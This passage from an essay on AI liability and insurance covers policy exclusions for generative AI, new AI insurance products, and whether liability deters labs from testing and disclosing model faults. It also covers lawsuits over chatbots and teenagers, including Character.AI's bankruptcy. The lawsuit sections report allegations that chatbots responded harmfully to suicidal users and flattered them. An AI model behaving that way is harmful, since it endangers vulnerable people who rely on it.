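Labs have trouble buying insurance for themselves too. According to CSIS, OpenAI had reportedly obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks by October 2025. Weil wants the law to require labs to insure against catastrophes. The lab in Ramakrishnan's example would have paid for the best safety regime only if it had about $35 billion of cover. Trout and colleagues think businesses that use or build AI agents could get cover in the billions by 2030, but expect the largest catastrophes to require government money.

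### Who excludes AI

Until recently, most business policies did not mention AI, so they covered many AI losses by default, which insurers call *silent coverage*. In January 2026, Verisk's Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* cites an estimate that about 82% of American property and casualty policies are based on ISO's forms.

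The broadest of the new forms, CG 40 47, excludes injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI from a company's general liability policy. It defines generative AI as a machine-learning system that is trained on data and can create content or responses (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*), which would include the bank's language model. A second form excludes only harms such as defamation, and a third excludes bodily injury and property damage under a company's product cover.

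These forms matter less to the bank than to a maker of household robots. A general liability policy covers injury, property damage and certain wrongs such as defamation, and the electrician's lost deposit is none of these. The bank would more likely claim under a policy for professional errors. The insurer W.R. Berkley has written an "absolute" exclusion for such policies and for directors' insurance. CSIS reports that the exclusion applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so Berkley might be able to refuse a claim merely because the person suing the bank alleged that it had used AI.

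The Information reported in April 2026 that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from business policies. Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most, according to PYMNTS. CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that filed such requests in 2026, including Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and AIG. In July, ISO confirmed that it was drafting further exclusions for AI agents.

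It is unclear how many customers have lost cover. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) cites a count of 2,369 records of generative-AI exclusions in force across 49 states by mid-2026. But an insurer can get approval for an exclusion without using it, and AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own. A Verisk executive who helped write the ISO forms didn't know how many insurers were adopting them, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). A lawyer in the same article expects wide adoption, but thinks some insurers will prefer to charge extra for the risk because a policy without AI cover is harder to sell.

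John Doyle, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October 2026 that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty". He added that there have been very few claims so far (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Another Marsh executive argues that insurers will be unable to separate AI from the other causes of a loss. A broker has a commercial interest in keeping cover broad, but the problem is real. If a bank employee wrongly refuses a loan after reading an AI summary of the application, it is hard to say whether the loss arose from AI.

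### What the new policies cover

Some insurers sell policies specifically for AI. PYMNTS reports coverage limits of $2 million to $50 million and annual premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand. The policies differ mainly in what they cover and how much the insurer checks beforehand.

Munich Re, a large German insurer, has sold a policy called aiSure since 2018. Munich Re and the customer agree on a target, such as a maximum error rate, and Munich Re pays if the system does worse. CSIS notes that Munich Re insures an AI tool for screening mortgages and did its own evaluation of the tool. This coverage is the closest real equivalent to insuring the bank's loan model, and it gives the insurer a direct reason to care how often the model is wrong.

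Testudo launched its insurance product in January 2026 for medium-sized and large companies that use generative AI. It covers lawsuits but not poor performance itself. AIUC writes policies of up to $50 million, and its customers include the voice-AI company ElevenLabs. It also maintains a certification standard, AIUC-1, which requires systems to pass technical tests every quarter.

Cowbell, which sells cyber insurance, will offer a policy for small and medium-sized American businesses from 1 January 2027. It applies to an "AI Incident", which includes an agent exceeding its authority, producing inaccurate output or discriminating against someone. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) lists many covered costs but gives no limits, prices or required tests. The policy may cover outsiders' claims for discrimination, copyright infringement,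 injury and property damage. A merely mistaken refusal, like the electrician's, does not clearly fit any of these categories.

In a 2025 survey by the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, over 90% of corporate insurance buyers said they needed cover for generative AI, and more than two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. But in August, Rosanes (2026) reported in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that no state-licensed insurer offered a product with approved wording (an "admitted" product) to replace the cover that the exclusions remove.

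### Does the price depend on the model?

No insurer appears to publish prices that depend on which model a customer uses, or to require safety evidence from the lab that trained it. CSIS says insurers often can't tell which models their customers run. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers at Lloyd's of London, surveyed its market in 2025 and found that insurers collected little information on customers' use of AI.

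The AIUC-1 standard has detailed rules for the business that builds or uses an agent, but none for the company that supplies the underlying model. AXA XL, another large insurer, offers an AI extension to its cyber policy only to companies that develop or deploy their own generative models. This excludes most operators, because they use a service such as ChatGPT instead.

A better model can still lead to a lower premium indirectly, through testing. If the lab improves the model and the bank's system makes fewer mistakes as a result, the system should do better in the tests, and an insurer such as Munich Re could charge less. But two systems with the same model can perform very differently because their instructions, filters and human checks differ. The bank can often improve its score by changing these, as Tsoy's operators do when they add their own safety training, so the lab benefits only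 if improving the model is the cheaper way to pass.

Trout and colleagues hope that labs will eventually share data with insurers, including which version of a model a customer uses, whether its filters are on and how often they block requests. Most of this data is about the customer, but an insurer that knew the model version could also compare claims across models, which no single operator can do. Suppose 1,000 customers use a model with a 2% yearly chance of a loss and another 1,000 use one with a 1% chance. The insurer would expect 20 losses a year from the first group and 10 from the second. Within a few years it would probably know which model was safer, but by then both labs might have replaced their models several times.

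An insurer can avoid this delay by testing the model before the policy starts, provided it can recognize a mistake. It could run 20,000 old loan applications through both versions of the bank's model and expect about 40 wrong refusals from one and 20 from the other. But someone has to decide which refusals are wrong, and a bank doesn't know whether the people it turned away would have repaid.

### What insurers did for electricity and cars

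The argument that insurers can act as private regulators relies mostly on historical examples. In 1894 property insurers helped found Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical equipment, which was causing a new kind of fire. Insurers came to informally require its mark on products, and building codes later referred to its standards. In 1959 car insurers set up an institute that publishes crash-test ratings. Trout and colleagues report that the risk of death or serious injury in a rollover was 27% lower in vehicles from 2010–2016 than in those from 1995–1999, and they attribute much of this to design changes prompted by the ratings.

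These cases are encouraging for pass-through. The insurers mainly covered building owners and drivers, yet their tests pressured the companies that made the products. An insurer of AI operators could do the same by testing the labs' models and publishing the results. AI insurance currently has no equivalent of the crash-test ratings that car buyers can compare.

Another example concerns anaesthetists, who are closer to AI operators. Their professional society and malpractice insurers pooled claims data to learn what was killing patients, and insurers cut premiums by 15–25% for those who followed the resulting advice. Deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. It is hard to say how much the discounts contributed, because doctors had many other reasons to adopt practices that saved lives.

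Trout, Dattani and Kvist describe how the same pressure could work in AI in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. A small software firm needs insurance to win contracts with large customers, so it has to adopt whatever safeguards the insurer demands. They admit that insurers still lack good models of the risks from frontier AI and can't effectively reward good behaviour without them. AIUC is in the business of building such models.

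### What insurers did for computer security

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who have studied cyber insurance, expect AI insurance to repeat its failures. Their 2025 paper, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, argues that two decades of cyber insurance did little to make customers more secure. Companies hid most attacks, so insurers didn't know how often they happened or what they cost. Attackers also changed their methods. In 2019 and 2020, a surge in ransomware, which locks a company's data until it pays, surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

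Insurers also had trouble telling careful customers from careless ones. They relied on long questionnaires that missed how a company had set up its defences, and a more thorough inspection might have driven the customer to another insurer. Most premiums therefore depended on revenue and industry, as in the first row of the bank's table, and a company that spent more on security often paid no less. They also lacked good evidence on which defences worked, partly because lawyers sometimes kept that information out of the records of an attack.

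Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that insurers may help AI companies avoid liability without making their systems safer. They make an exception for self-driving cars, whose crashes are visible and common enough to count. Loan decisions are also very common, but their errors are hard to see. Strict operator liability could help, since it would give applicants a reason to report wrong refusals, and the insurer would keep a record of the claims.

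The best counterexample is multi-factor authentication, which requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, credits nervous cyber insurers with making it standard. Many insurers now demand it before covering a company. Trout and colleagues agree that this is an improvement but think it came too late. They argue that the ransomware surge might have been milder if insurers had agreed on minimum requirements earlier.

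They also compare insurers by loss ratio, the share of premiums that goes to paying claims. The gap between the best and worst quartiles of large American cyber insurers grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, when ransomware was spreading. They take this as a sign that the better insurers prevented losses. But an insurer can also get a low loss ratio by charging more or by choosing customers who were already careful, and neither makes customers more secure.

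A German survey comes closer to measuring security. Over four years, losses from cyberattacks rose by about 70% among insured businesses and by 250% across the economy, but companies that buy cyber insurance may take security more seriously to begin with. Schwarcz and Wolff are still probably too pessimistic if they think cyber insurers achieved almost nothing, though the evidence doesn't show how much insurers achieved.

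For alignment, it matters more who made the changes. A company can turn on multi-factor authentication without its software supplier fixing any flaws in the code. Similarly, the bank's extra check on loan refusals protects borrowers but leaves the lab's model unchanged.

Existing security requirements will also do little to limit harm from AI. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence on AI risks to insurers, examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents from about April 2025 to March 2026. Hinton reports that in 329 of them, no standard cyber defence would have prevented or much reduced the harm. For example, requiring a second proof of identity helps a bank confirm who logged in to its system, but doesn't help it check whether the system was right to refuse the electrician.

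Both sides want better data. Schwarcz and Wolff want the law to require companies to report AI incidents, because they don't trust insurers to collect the information. Trout and colleagues want insurers to pool their claims data, but accept that governments will have to make companies disclose severe incidents. They add that much of the data on AI failures, such as how often a system invents facts, is less sensitive than data on cyberattacks, because it can't help attackers or reveal personal details.

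### Operators without insurance

An exclusion doesn't always weaken the demand for safer models. The better version of the model saves the bank €500,000 a year in damages if the bank is uninsured, but nothing if the bank is insured at the same premium for either version. A solvent bank with no insurance therefore has a stronger reason to press the lab for improvements than a bank with such a policy.

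The exclusion that Trout and colleagues recommend could have a similar effect. The bank would be insured against its own mistakes but would have to pay for faults in the model, so it would have good reason to care about the model's quality. But it would lose the insurer's help in judging that quality, and the lab's standard contract would still prevent it from recovering much of what it paid.

Smaller operators are more likely to cut back on AI. CSIS worries that American businesses will treat an activity they can't insure as illegal, partly because customers often refuse to deal with uninsured suppliers. Riedenstein thinks this could improve safety in the long run, since developers would need better standards and testing to win back insurers and customers. That would happen only if insurers were willing to reconsider. Exclusions such as Berkley's apply equally to tested and untested models,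 so improving a model doesn't get the operator or the lab any more cover.

Other small operators will keep operating without insurance and become judgment-proof. In the earlier example with 100 operators, the developer skipped a $600,000 round of testing because operators that could pay only half of a loss had too little to gain from it. Full insurance priced by measured risk would solve this, because testing would lower the operators' premiums by at least $1 million in total. Victims would also receive full compensation. If insurers exclude AI, the operators can again pay only half of a loss, and the developer again skips the testing.

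A legislature could require operators to carry insurance, as the European Parliament's 2020 draft would have done. Small operators would then have to pay for the whole risk through their premiums, though Geistfeld objects that the insurance would sometimes duplicate the victim's own cover. But the requirement would let insurers decide who may use AI. As long as insurers exclude AI from ordinary policies and sell only limited replacements, a small firm might be unable to get insurance, however good its model was.

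## Whether liability discourages developers from finding and revealing faults

Insurers, operators and courts depend on what labs know about their own models. A common objection to liability is that it gives labs a reason to learn less about their models, or to keep what they know to themselves. A lab that suspects a fault has to decide whether to test for it, record the result, tell the operators that use the model, and tell the public. Liability can affect these decisions differently. For example, a lab may test a model thoroughly while its lawyers keep the results out of writing.

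Ramakrishnan notes that companies have reasons to avoid bad news even without liability, because it can hurt sales and attract unwanted attention. Lawsuits add to those reasons because test results can help a victim prove that a product caused an injury. The results can also show that the company knew about the danger, which may lead to punitive damages.

### Whether to test

Economic theory supports strict liability more than this objection suggests. Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, studied when companies and people will pay to find out how dangerous their activities are. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, summarize Shavell's finding that strict liability leads to the right amount of investigation, while the effect of negligence depends on the details of the rule.

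Suppose there is a 20% chance that a lab's model has a fault that would cause €1 million of harm. A test that would reveal the fault costs €50,000, and repairing it costs €300,000. Testing the model, and repairing it if necessary, costs €110,000 on average and prevents €200,000 of expected harm. The table shows whether a lab that is liable to the victims would do this.

| Liability rule | Lab's expected cost without the test | Lab's expected cost with the test | Does it test? |
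|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, and all victims can prove their case | €200,000 | €110,000 | Yes |
| Strict liability, but without the test only 40% can prove their case | €80,000 | €110,000 | No |
| Negligence, if courts blame the lab only for faults it knew about | 0 | €110,000 | No |
| Negligence, if courts blame the lab for skipping a reasonable test | €200,000 | €110,000 | Yes |

Strict liability fails in the second row because victims must still prove that the model harmed them, and the lab's own tests may be the best evidence that it did.

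The legal scholar Wendy Wagner describes a similar problem with chemicals in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997). She argues that a manufacturer can generally avoid liability for long-term harm by doing no research, because victims need scientific evidence of causation before they can sue, and nobody but the manufacturer is likely to produce it. A manufacturer that does the research may supply that evidence, and courts don't reliably protect manufacturers for having tested well. When Wagner wrote, no toxicity research was available for over 80% of the chemicals on the market. A 1998 government study, cited in *Deciphering the Chemical Soup*, covered about 3,000 chemicals that the United States produced or imported in the largest amounts. It found no public toxicity data for nearly half of them and a full set of basic data for only 7%.

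These figures don't show how much of the ignorance was due to liability, since Wagner also blames markets and regulators. The argument is also about diseases that appear decades later and have many possible causes. Wagner makes an exception for harms that appear immediately or can be traced to one substance.

Many AI harms fall under this exception, because a car crash or a conversation with a chatbot usually leaves evidence. The electrician's case is harder. She knows immediately that the bank has refused her, but showing that the model treats irregular income as a sign of trouble would require comparing thousands of applications, and only the bank and its suppliers have that data.

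Insurance can also give an operator a reason not to learn how risky its model is. Suppose a small operator's model will lead to claims of either €20,000 or €100,000 a year, with equal probability. If nobody knows which, a fair premium is €60,000. A test would change the premium to €20,000 or €100,000. The average is the same, but the operator faces more risk. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that a risk-averse company may then prefer not to know, unless the information helps it prevent enough accidents.

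### When the operator pays and the lab has the results

Under strict operator liability, the operator pays the damages, but the developer knows most about the model. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) examines a similar situation, in which a seller can test its product and its customers bear the harm. In the AI case, the customers are the operators, and their harm is the damages they have to pay.

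A seller that isn't liable reveals good results and hides bad ones. Customers are suspicious of sellers that disclose no results, but they can't tell whether such a seller has a bad result or hasn't tested.

To see how this affects testing, suppose that each of several labs has 100 potential customers, who value its model at amounts spread evenly between zero and €100,000 a year. The model costs nothing to run. Each customer will owe damages of either €20,000 or €60,000 a year, with equal probability. Half of the labs can spend €200,000 on a test to find out which, and the others can't test. Polinsky and Shavell's formulas give the following profits, before the cost of the test.

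| What customers know | Damages they expect | Lab's yearly profit |
|---|---|---|
| The lab has shown them a good result | €20,000 | €1,600,000 |
| The lab has shown them a bad result | €60,000 | €400,000 |
| The lab has not tested | €40,000 | €900,000 |
| The lab is silent, and may be hiding a bad result | €46,667 | €711,000 |

If labs may withhold test results, a lab that tests earns €1.6 million after a good result and €711,000 after a bad one. Testing raises its average profit by €444,000, so it pays for the test. If labs must publish every result, testing raises average profit by only €100,000, so the lab doesn't test. A duty to disclose can therefore leave operators with less information.

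However, Polinsky and Shavell assume that sellers can't repair a product they find to be dangerous. If the lab could turn a bad model into a good one for less than €1 million, it would test even if it had to publish the result. A duty to disclose is thus most likely to discourage tests for problems that labs don't yet know how to fix, which may include some of the most serious ones in alignment.

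The example also supports strict operator liability, because operators that must pay for mistakes will pay more for a model they can inspect or one that comes with convincing test results. But this gives labs no reason to volunteer bad results.

Labs would be more willing to disclose faults if they were strictly liable themselves. Polinsky and Shavell show that a liable seller wants its customers to know about a danger if they can take precautions against it. A lab that had to compensate the electrician would want to warn the bank to double-check applicants with irregular incomes. If the bank pays instead, the same warning mainly lowers the price the lab can charge. A liable lab may still hesitate to put the warning in writing because a victim could use it in court, a risk that Polinsky and Shavell's model leaves out.

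### What lawyers did to breach reports

The best evidence on record-keeping comes from American companies that suffered cyberattacks. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than 60 people, including lawyers, technical investigators, insurers and regulators. Companies often had an outside lawyer hire the investigators, because American courts let companies withhold some communications with lawyers and some documents prepared for a lawsuit. The security firm CrowdStrike reported that outside lawyers directed 49% of its investigations in 2020.

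The lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements and limited their contact with the company's staff. They also insisted on investigators who didn't know the company's network well, and increasingly asked for no final report. They routinely refused to give insurers, regulators or the police anything in writing. Some intervened before an attack had happened. FAIR Institute's *Academic Study Uncovers How Legal Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* quotes the study's finding that lawyers tried to prevent risk assessments that showed, for example with red labels, glaring weaknesses.

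After a court ordered Capital One to give plaintiffs its report on the 2019 theft of 100 million customers' data, lawyers restricted written reports even further, according to Route Fifty's *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (2022). In *Privilege Under Pressure* (Dissent, 2025), lawyers at the firm Greenberg Traurig advise companies to assume that their communications with investigators will not be protected. The article also notes that a California law allows claims of $100 to $750 per affected person, so a breach affecting a million Californians could cost a company $100 million to $750 million.

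Interviews can't measure how much security suffered, and Schwarcz and colleagues mention that secrecy also helps lawyers keep control of a profitable business. The interviews do show, however, that the threat of lawsuits can affect what companies record much more than what they investigate. Companies still wanted to know how the attackers had got in, but they wrote down and shared less of what they learned, so other companies and insurers couldn't learn from it. If AI labs behaved the same way, testing might continue, but banks and insurers would have much less information to base their decisions on.

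Strict liability should make developers somewhat more willing to find and reveal faults, because victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness and companies would have less reason to hide evidence of it. Ramakrishnan thinks this would solve the problem only partly at most, because evidence of bad behaviour would still lead to punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering. He thinks abolishing these would weaken the incentive to be careful. His objection applies mainly to the United States, since European courts rarely award punitive damages.

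### Releasing a model without logs

Ramakrishnan also thinks strict liability could encourage a lab to release a model in a way that leaves less evidence. A lab that hosts its model can keep logs of what customers do with it, but if it publishes the weights instead, the victims of a cyberattack may never find out which model the attacker used.

Suppose a lab's hosted model has a 1% chance of enabling an attack that causes €100 million of damage, and victims could use the logs to prove the connection 80% of the time. Publishing the weights would double the chance of an attack to 2% but reduce the chance of proof to 10%. Under strict liability, the lab's expected damages would be €800,000 if it hosted the model and €200,000 if it published the weights, so liability would give the lab a financial incentive to choose the more dangerous release.

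A negligence rule could reverse this. If courts considered hosting the model careful and publishing it careless, the lab would owe nothing for the hosted model and still face €200,000 for the published one. If they considered both careful, it would owe nothing either way. Liability is also not the only consideration, since a lab that gives its model away loses the fees it could have charged for access.

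The problem is smaller when a known operator makes the decision. The electrician knows which bank refused her and can sue it even if the lab kept no logs. But strict operator liability would offer little to the victim of an anonymous AI agent, because the victim would first have to find out who was running it.

### When both sides cite the same tests

Recent lawsuits show that doing little testing is also risky for a lab. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They allege that Sam Altman, its chief executive, brought forward the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by a day, which "compressed months of planned safety evaluation into just one week", and that he overruled staff who wanted more time to look for dangers. Ramakrishnan lists several other complaints with similar allegations.

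OpenAI relies on the same tests for its defence. In its November 2025 answer, it says that the tests covered risks to users' mental health and that GPT-4o passed, citing its published scorecard. These are only the two sides' claims, but they suggest that under negligence a lab needs good tests to defend itself and would be in a much worse position if it had done none.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that careful labs can reduce their liability by documenting their safety work. It cites research on nuclear power in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that good records of how a company manages risk can reduce its liability and make insurance easier to get. It contrasts this with Japan before the Fukushima disaster, where the nuclear industry's governance encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts.

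The comparison with nuclear operators and makers of aviation software is a little too favourable to liability, because regulators require those companies to keep records. Good records also help most under negligence, where care is a defence. Under strict liability, a lab with perfect records pays the same compensation as a lab with none, though the records may protect it from punitive damages.

Some scholars prefer negligence to strict liability because it reveals more information. Victims who must prove carelessness investigate the company's decisions, and such lawsuits have helped prompt recalls in the car industry. Ramakrishnan thinks it is unfair to put this burden on victims whose case is already clear. He adds that the plaintiffs suing OpenAI have good reason to investigate anyway, since evidence of serious wrongdoing can increase the damages.

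A claimant has little reason to investigate the lab when the operator is strictly liable. The electrician can collect her €5,000 from the bank without learning anything about how the lab tested its model. The bank has the resources to investigate, but little incentive, because the lab's standard contract lets it recover little from the lab. Strict operator liability could make compensation easier to get but leave the public knowing less about the labs.

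### Does interpretability raise a lab's exposure?

Interpretability research can help a lab repair its model, but it can also help victims show what went wrong. Let r be the share of the harm that remains after the repair, and let s be the factor by which the research increases a victim's chance of winning. Ignoring punitive damages, the research lowers the expected damages only if:

r × s < 1

Suppose only 40% of the 200 applicants the bank wrongly refuses each year can prove that the refusal was wrong, so the bank pays €400,000 instead of €1 million. Researchers at the lab then discover how the model uses irregular income, and their findings let 80% of victims prove their case. The bank's bill doubles to €800,000 if the lab does nothing. Halving the errors would bring the bill back to €400,000, so the bank benefits only if the lab removes more than half of them.

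This weakens the argument that a strictly liable operator will pay for a model it can inspect. A bank may prefer to keep its model hard to understand if that lets it escape most claims. The problem would disappear if the law presumed that a refusal was wrong unless the bank could justify it. Nearly all victims would then win anyway, so understanding the model better could only help the bank, by preventing mistakes or showing that a refusal was right.

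In other cases s is close to 1. For example, a chatbot's messages to a suicidal teenager are on record, so the family's lawyers don't need to know what happened inside the model. In such cases, any repair that interpretability makes possible would reduce the damages.

Finding and repairing a fault gives a lab good evidence of care if it faces a negligence claim, but finding something worrying that it doesn't know how to fix and releasing the model anyway creates evidence against it. Interpretability work is thus most likely to increase a lab's exposure to these claims while the methods can reveal problems but not solve them.

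### Making ignorance more expensive

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages for a lab that harms someone and has failed to take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or has not hired competent independent investigators. In the first example, a strictly liable lab skipped a test because only 40% of victims could prove their case without it. Increasing damages by half for labs that don't test would raise the lab's expected cost of skipping the test from €80,000 to €120,000, so it would instead pay €110,000 to test and repair the model. If only 10% of victims could prove their case without the test, damages would have to be at least 5.5 times as high. If no victims could, no increase would give the lab a reason to test.

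For such cases, courts would have to change what victims must prove. Wagner criticizes courts for making victims supply missing research even when the manufacturer could have done it. A court could instead presume that an untested model caused the victim's harm if a reasonable test would have looked for that kind of harm.

Schwarcz and colleagues propose keeping the investigation of a cyberattack confidential, whether or not a lawyer was involved, but requiring the company to disclose specific technical evidence and analysis. Investigators could then write frank reports and recommend improvements without having to give them to plaintiffs. For AI, the main difficulty would be deciding which facts a lab must disclose, since too short a list would do more to protect the lab than to inform others.

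Trout and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of severe AI incidents and a voluntary, anonymous database for other incidents, modelled on one that NASA runs for aviation. They also want insurers to encourage or require a structured technical report before settling a major claim. An insured bank would then have a financial reason to put its findings in writing, but it would still need the lab's help to explain a fault in the model.

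Mandatory disclosure of incidents does not stop labs from avoiding testing. Polinsky and Shavell note that disclosure rules would do no harm if the government could also perfectly control how much companies test, but real testing rules have gaps. American bicycle makers have to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers have to test how well a mattress resists a flame but not whether its smoke is toxic. An AI lab could similarly pass every required test and run no others.

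Independent evaluators could choose their own tests, but Ramakrishnan points out that they currently depend on the labs' voluntary cooperation for access to models. Former lab employees founded many of the leading evaluation groups, and he thinks it reasonable to suppose that many of the groups' experts still own shares in the labs. A legal right of access would at least let evaluators publish bad results without fear of losing access. A lab would also gain less from not looking for a fault if someone else was likely to find it.

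## What developers changed when they were themselves the operators

When a lab runs its own chatbot, it is both developer and operator, so victims can sue the company that trained the model, with no bank, liability cap or insurance exclusion in between. If a lab won't retrain its model when it faces lawsuits itself, it is unlikely to retrain it because a customer has to pay damages. The lawsuits so far rely mainly on negligence, product liability and consumer-protection law, so they show how labs respond to legal exposure in general, not to strict liability in particular.

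### Chatbots and teenagers

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the Character.AI companion chatbots, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead. Unlike most American courts so far, the judge treated the software as a product, at least for the claims about the app's design.

The Raine family sued OpenAI in August 2025, and seven more lawsuits followed in November. Tech Observer's *OpenAI Faces Product Liability Lawsuit Over Alleged ChatGPT Harm* describes a May 2026 complaint in which Paul Hebert alleges that ChatGPT harmed him psychologically and that OpenAI did not respond to four notifications about suicide. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, followed by British Columbia in September and eight more American states on 14 October, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI,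 Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

The table sets the main lawsuits beside the changes that came after them.

| Lawsuit | What the company changed afterwards | Where the change was |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies (October 2024) | Crisis-line messages, reminders after an hour of use, a separate model for teenagers (December 2024) | Model and product |
| Further families sue Character Technologies (to September 2025) | Age checks, and no open-ended chats for under-18s (November 2025) | Product |
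| Raine v. OpenAI (August 2025) | Parental controls (September 2025), retrained default model (October 2025) | Model and product |
| Seven more suits against OpenAI (November 2025) | Age prediction (January 2026), GPT-4o withdrawn from ChatGPT (February 2026) | Product |
| Florida v. OpenAI (June 2026) | ChatGPT for Teens, with stricter safeguards and parental controls (August 2026) | Mainly product |

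OpenAI's retraining is the clearest case of alignment investment. On the day the Raines sued, the company acknowledged that its safety training could become less reliable in long conversations. It then worked with more than 170 mental-health experts to change how its default model responds to people in distress. By OpenAI's own measurements, the new version gave 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards. The company also added testing for emotional reliance on the chatbot to its standard safety tests for new models.

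Parental controls let a parent set limits and receive a warning if the system detects that a teenager may be in serious danger, but the model can give the same answers as before. Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for under-18s also left the model unchanged. The ban still counts as conservative deployment, because the company gave up some of its most devoted users.

### What else could explain the changes

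The timing suggests that lawsuits prompted these changes, but some of the work had started earlier. OpenAI introduced reminders to take a break about three weeks before the Raine lawsuit. It had also trained GPT-5, released that month, to flatter users less. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, the model in many of the complaints, it said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT for Teens came out two months before the eight states sued, so their lawsuits can't have caused it, though OpenAI may have expected them.

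Regulators and the press were also involved. A group of 44 attorneys general wrote to chatbot companies the day before the Raines sued, and the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. The following month, California passed a law requiring their operators to have a procedure for suicidal users and to remind minors to take breaks. Character.AI mentioned news reports and questions from regulators when it announced its ban for under-18s.

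Meta, which was not a defendant in the Garcia or Raine cases, offers a rough comparison. In August 2025 Reuters published parts of Meta's internal rules, which had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Within about two weeks, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm or romance with teenagers. Press coverage and senators' anger were apparently enough to make Meta change its training without a lawsuit from a bereaved family.

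The lawsuits still mattered, since they produced much of the publicity. Garcia and Adam Raine's father testified in the Senate in September 2025, and Garcia campaigned for the California law. But supporters of strict operator liability are counting on the cost of damages, not on publicity. A case about an electrician's €5,000 deposit is unlikely to lead to a Senate hearing, so a bank's liability would have to work mostly through money.

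The states' lawsuits could change the model more directly than damages do. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026), the eight states want both financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards. A judge could order OpenAI to change how ChatGPT responds to a suicidal teenager even if parental controls would be cheaper. The penalties could also be large. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* notes that states won $942 million from Meta with the same kind of consumer-protection claim. OpenAI responded to the suits by pointing to the protections it already had.

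### What is left of Character.AI

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It had settled the families' cases earlier in the year for an undisclosed amount, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in Futurism. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026).

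The lawsuits contributed to the collapse but probably didn't cause it. The company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million, according to 404 Media figures cited in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Koebler reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026) that the company considered its business unsustainable even without the legal costs.

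In early December a buyer won the auction for Character.AI's platform with a bid of over $32 million. Of that, $24.7 million is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney will pay another $20 million to license some of the technology if a judge approves both deals at a hearing on 7 and 8 December. Together the deals would bring in $44.7 million in cash. Investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023, and Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts its debts at more than $50 million.

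Suppose 20 more families had valid claims of $5 million each and no insurance covered them. If the bankruptcy cost $10 million and the company owed its other creditors $50 million, $34.7 million would remain to meet claims of $150 million. If all the claims ranked equally, each family would receive about $1.2 million. If the other creditors had security over the company's assets, the families would receive nothing.

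The buyer would not have to make up the difference. Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) says that the company wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of all claims, as far as bankruptcy law allows. The new owner would then have a reason to avoid future lawsuits, but families with old claims would have to seek compensation from someone else. Garcia had also sued Google, a much richer defendant and the kind of backer few small operators have. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in 2024 in a deal that gave it a licence to Character.AI's technology and brought the founders back to Google.

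Regulators have tried to attach conditions to the sale. In October a coalition of state attorneys general told the court that any buyer would have to deal with child safety, age checks and privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Later, 42 of them objected to the transfer of users' chats. Character.AI says in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the buyer will not receive under-18s' accounts or data.

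Character.AI doesn't entirely fit the theory that a company with little left to lose will be careless, since it shut teenagers out of open-ended chats while it was already losing money. It may have hoped to keep regulators away or remain attractive to a buyer. But it also saved money by adapting open-weight models instead of developing its own, so it did less of the training itself after facing lawsuits over what its model told children.

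### When the lab's own tests cause the harm

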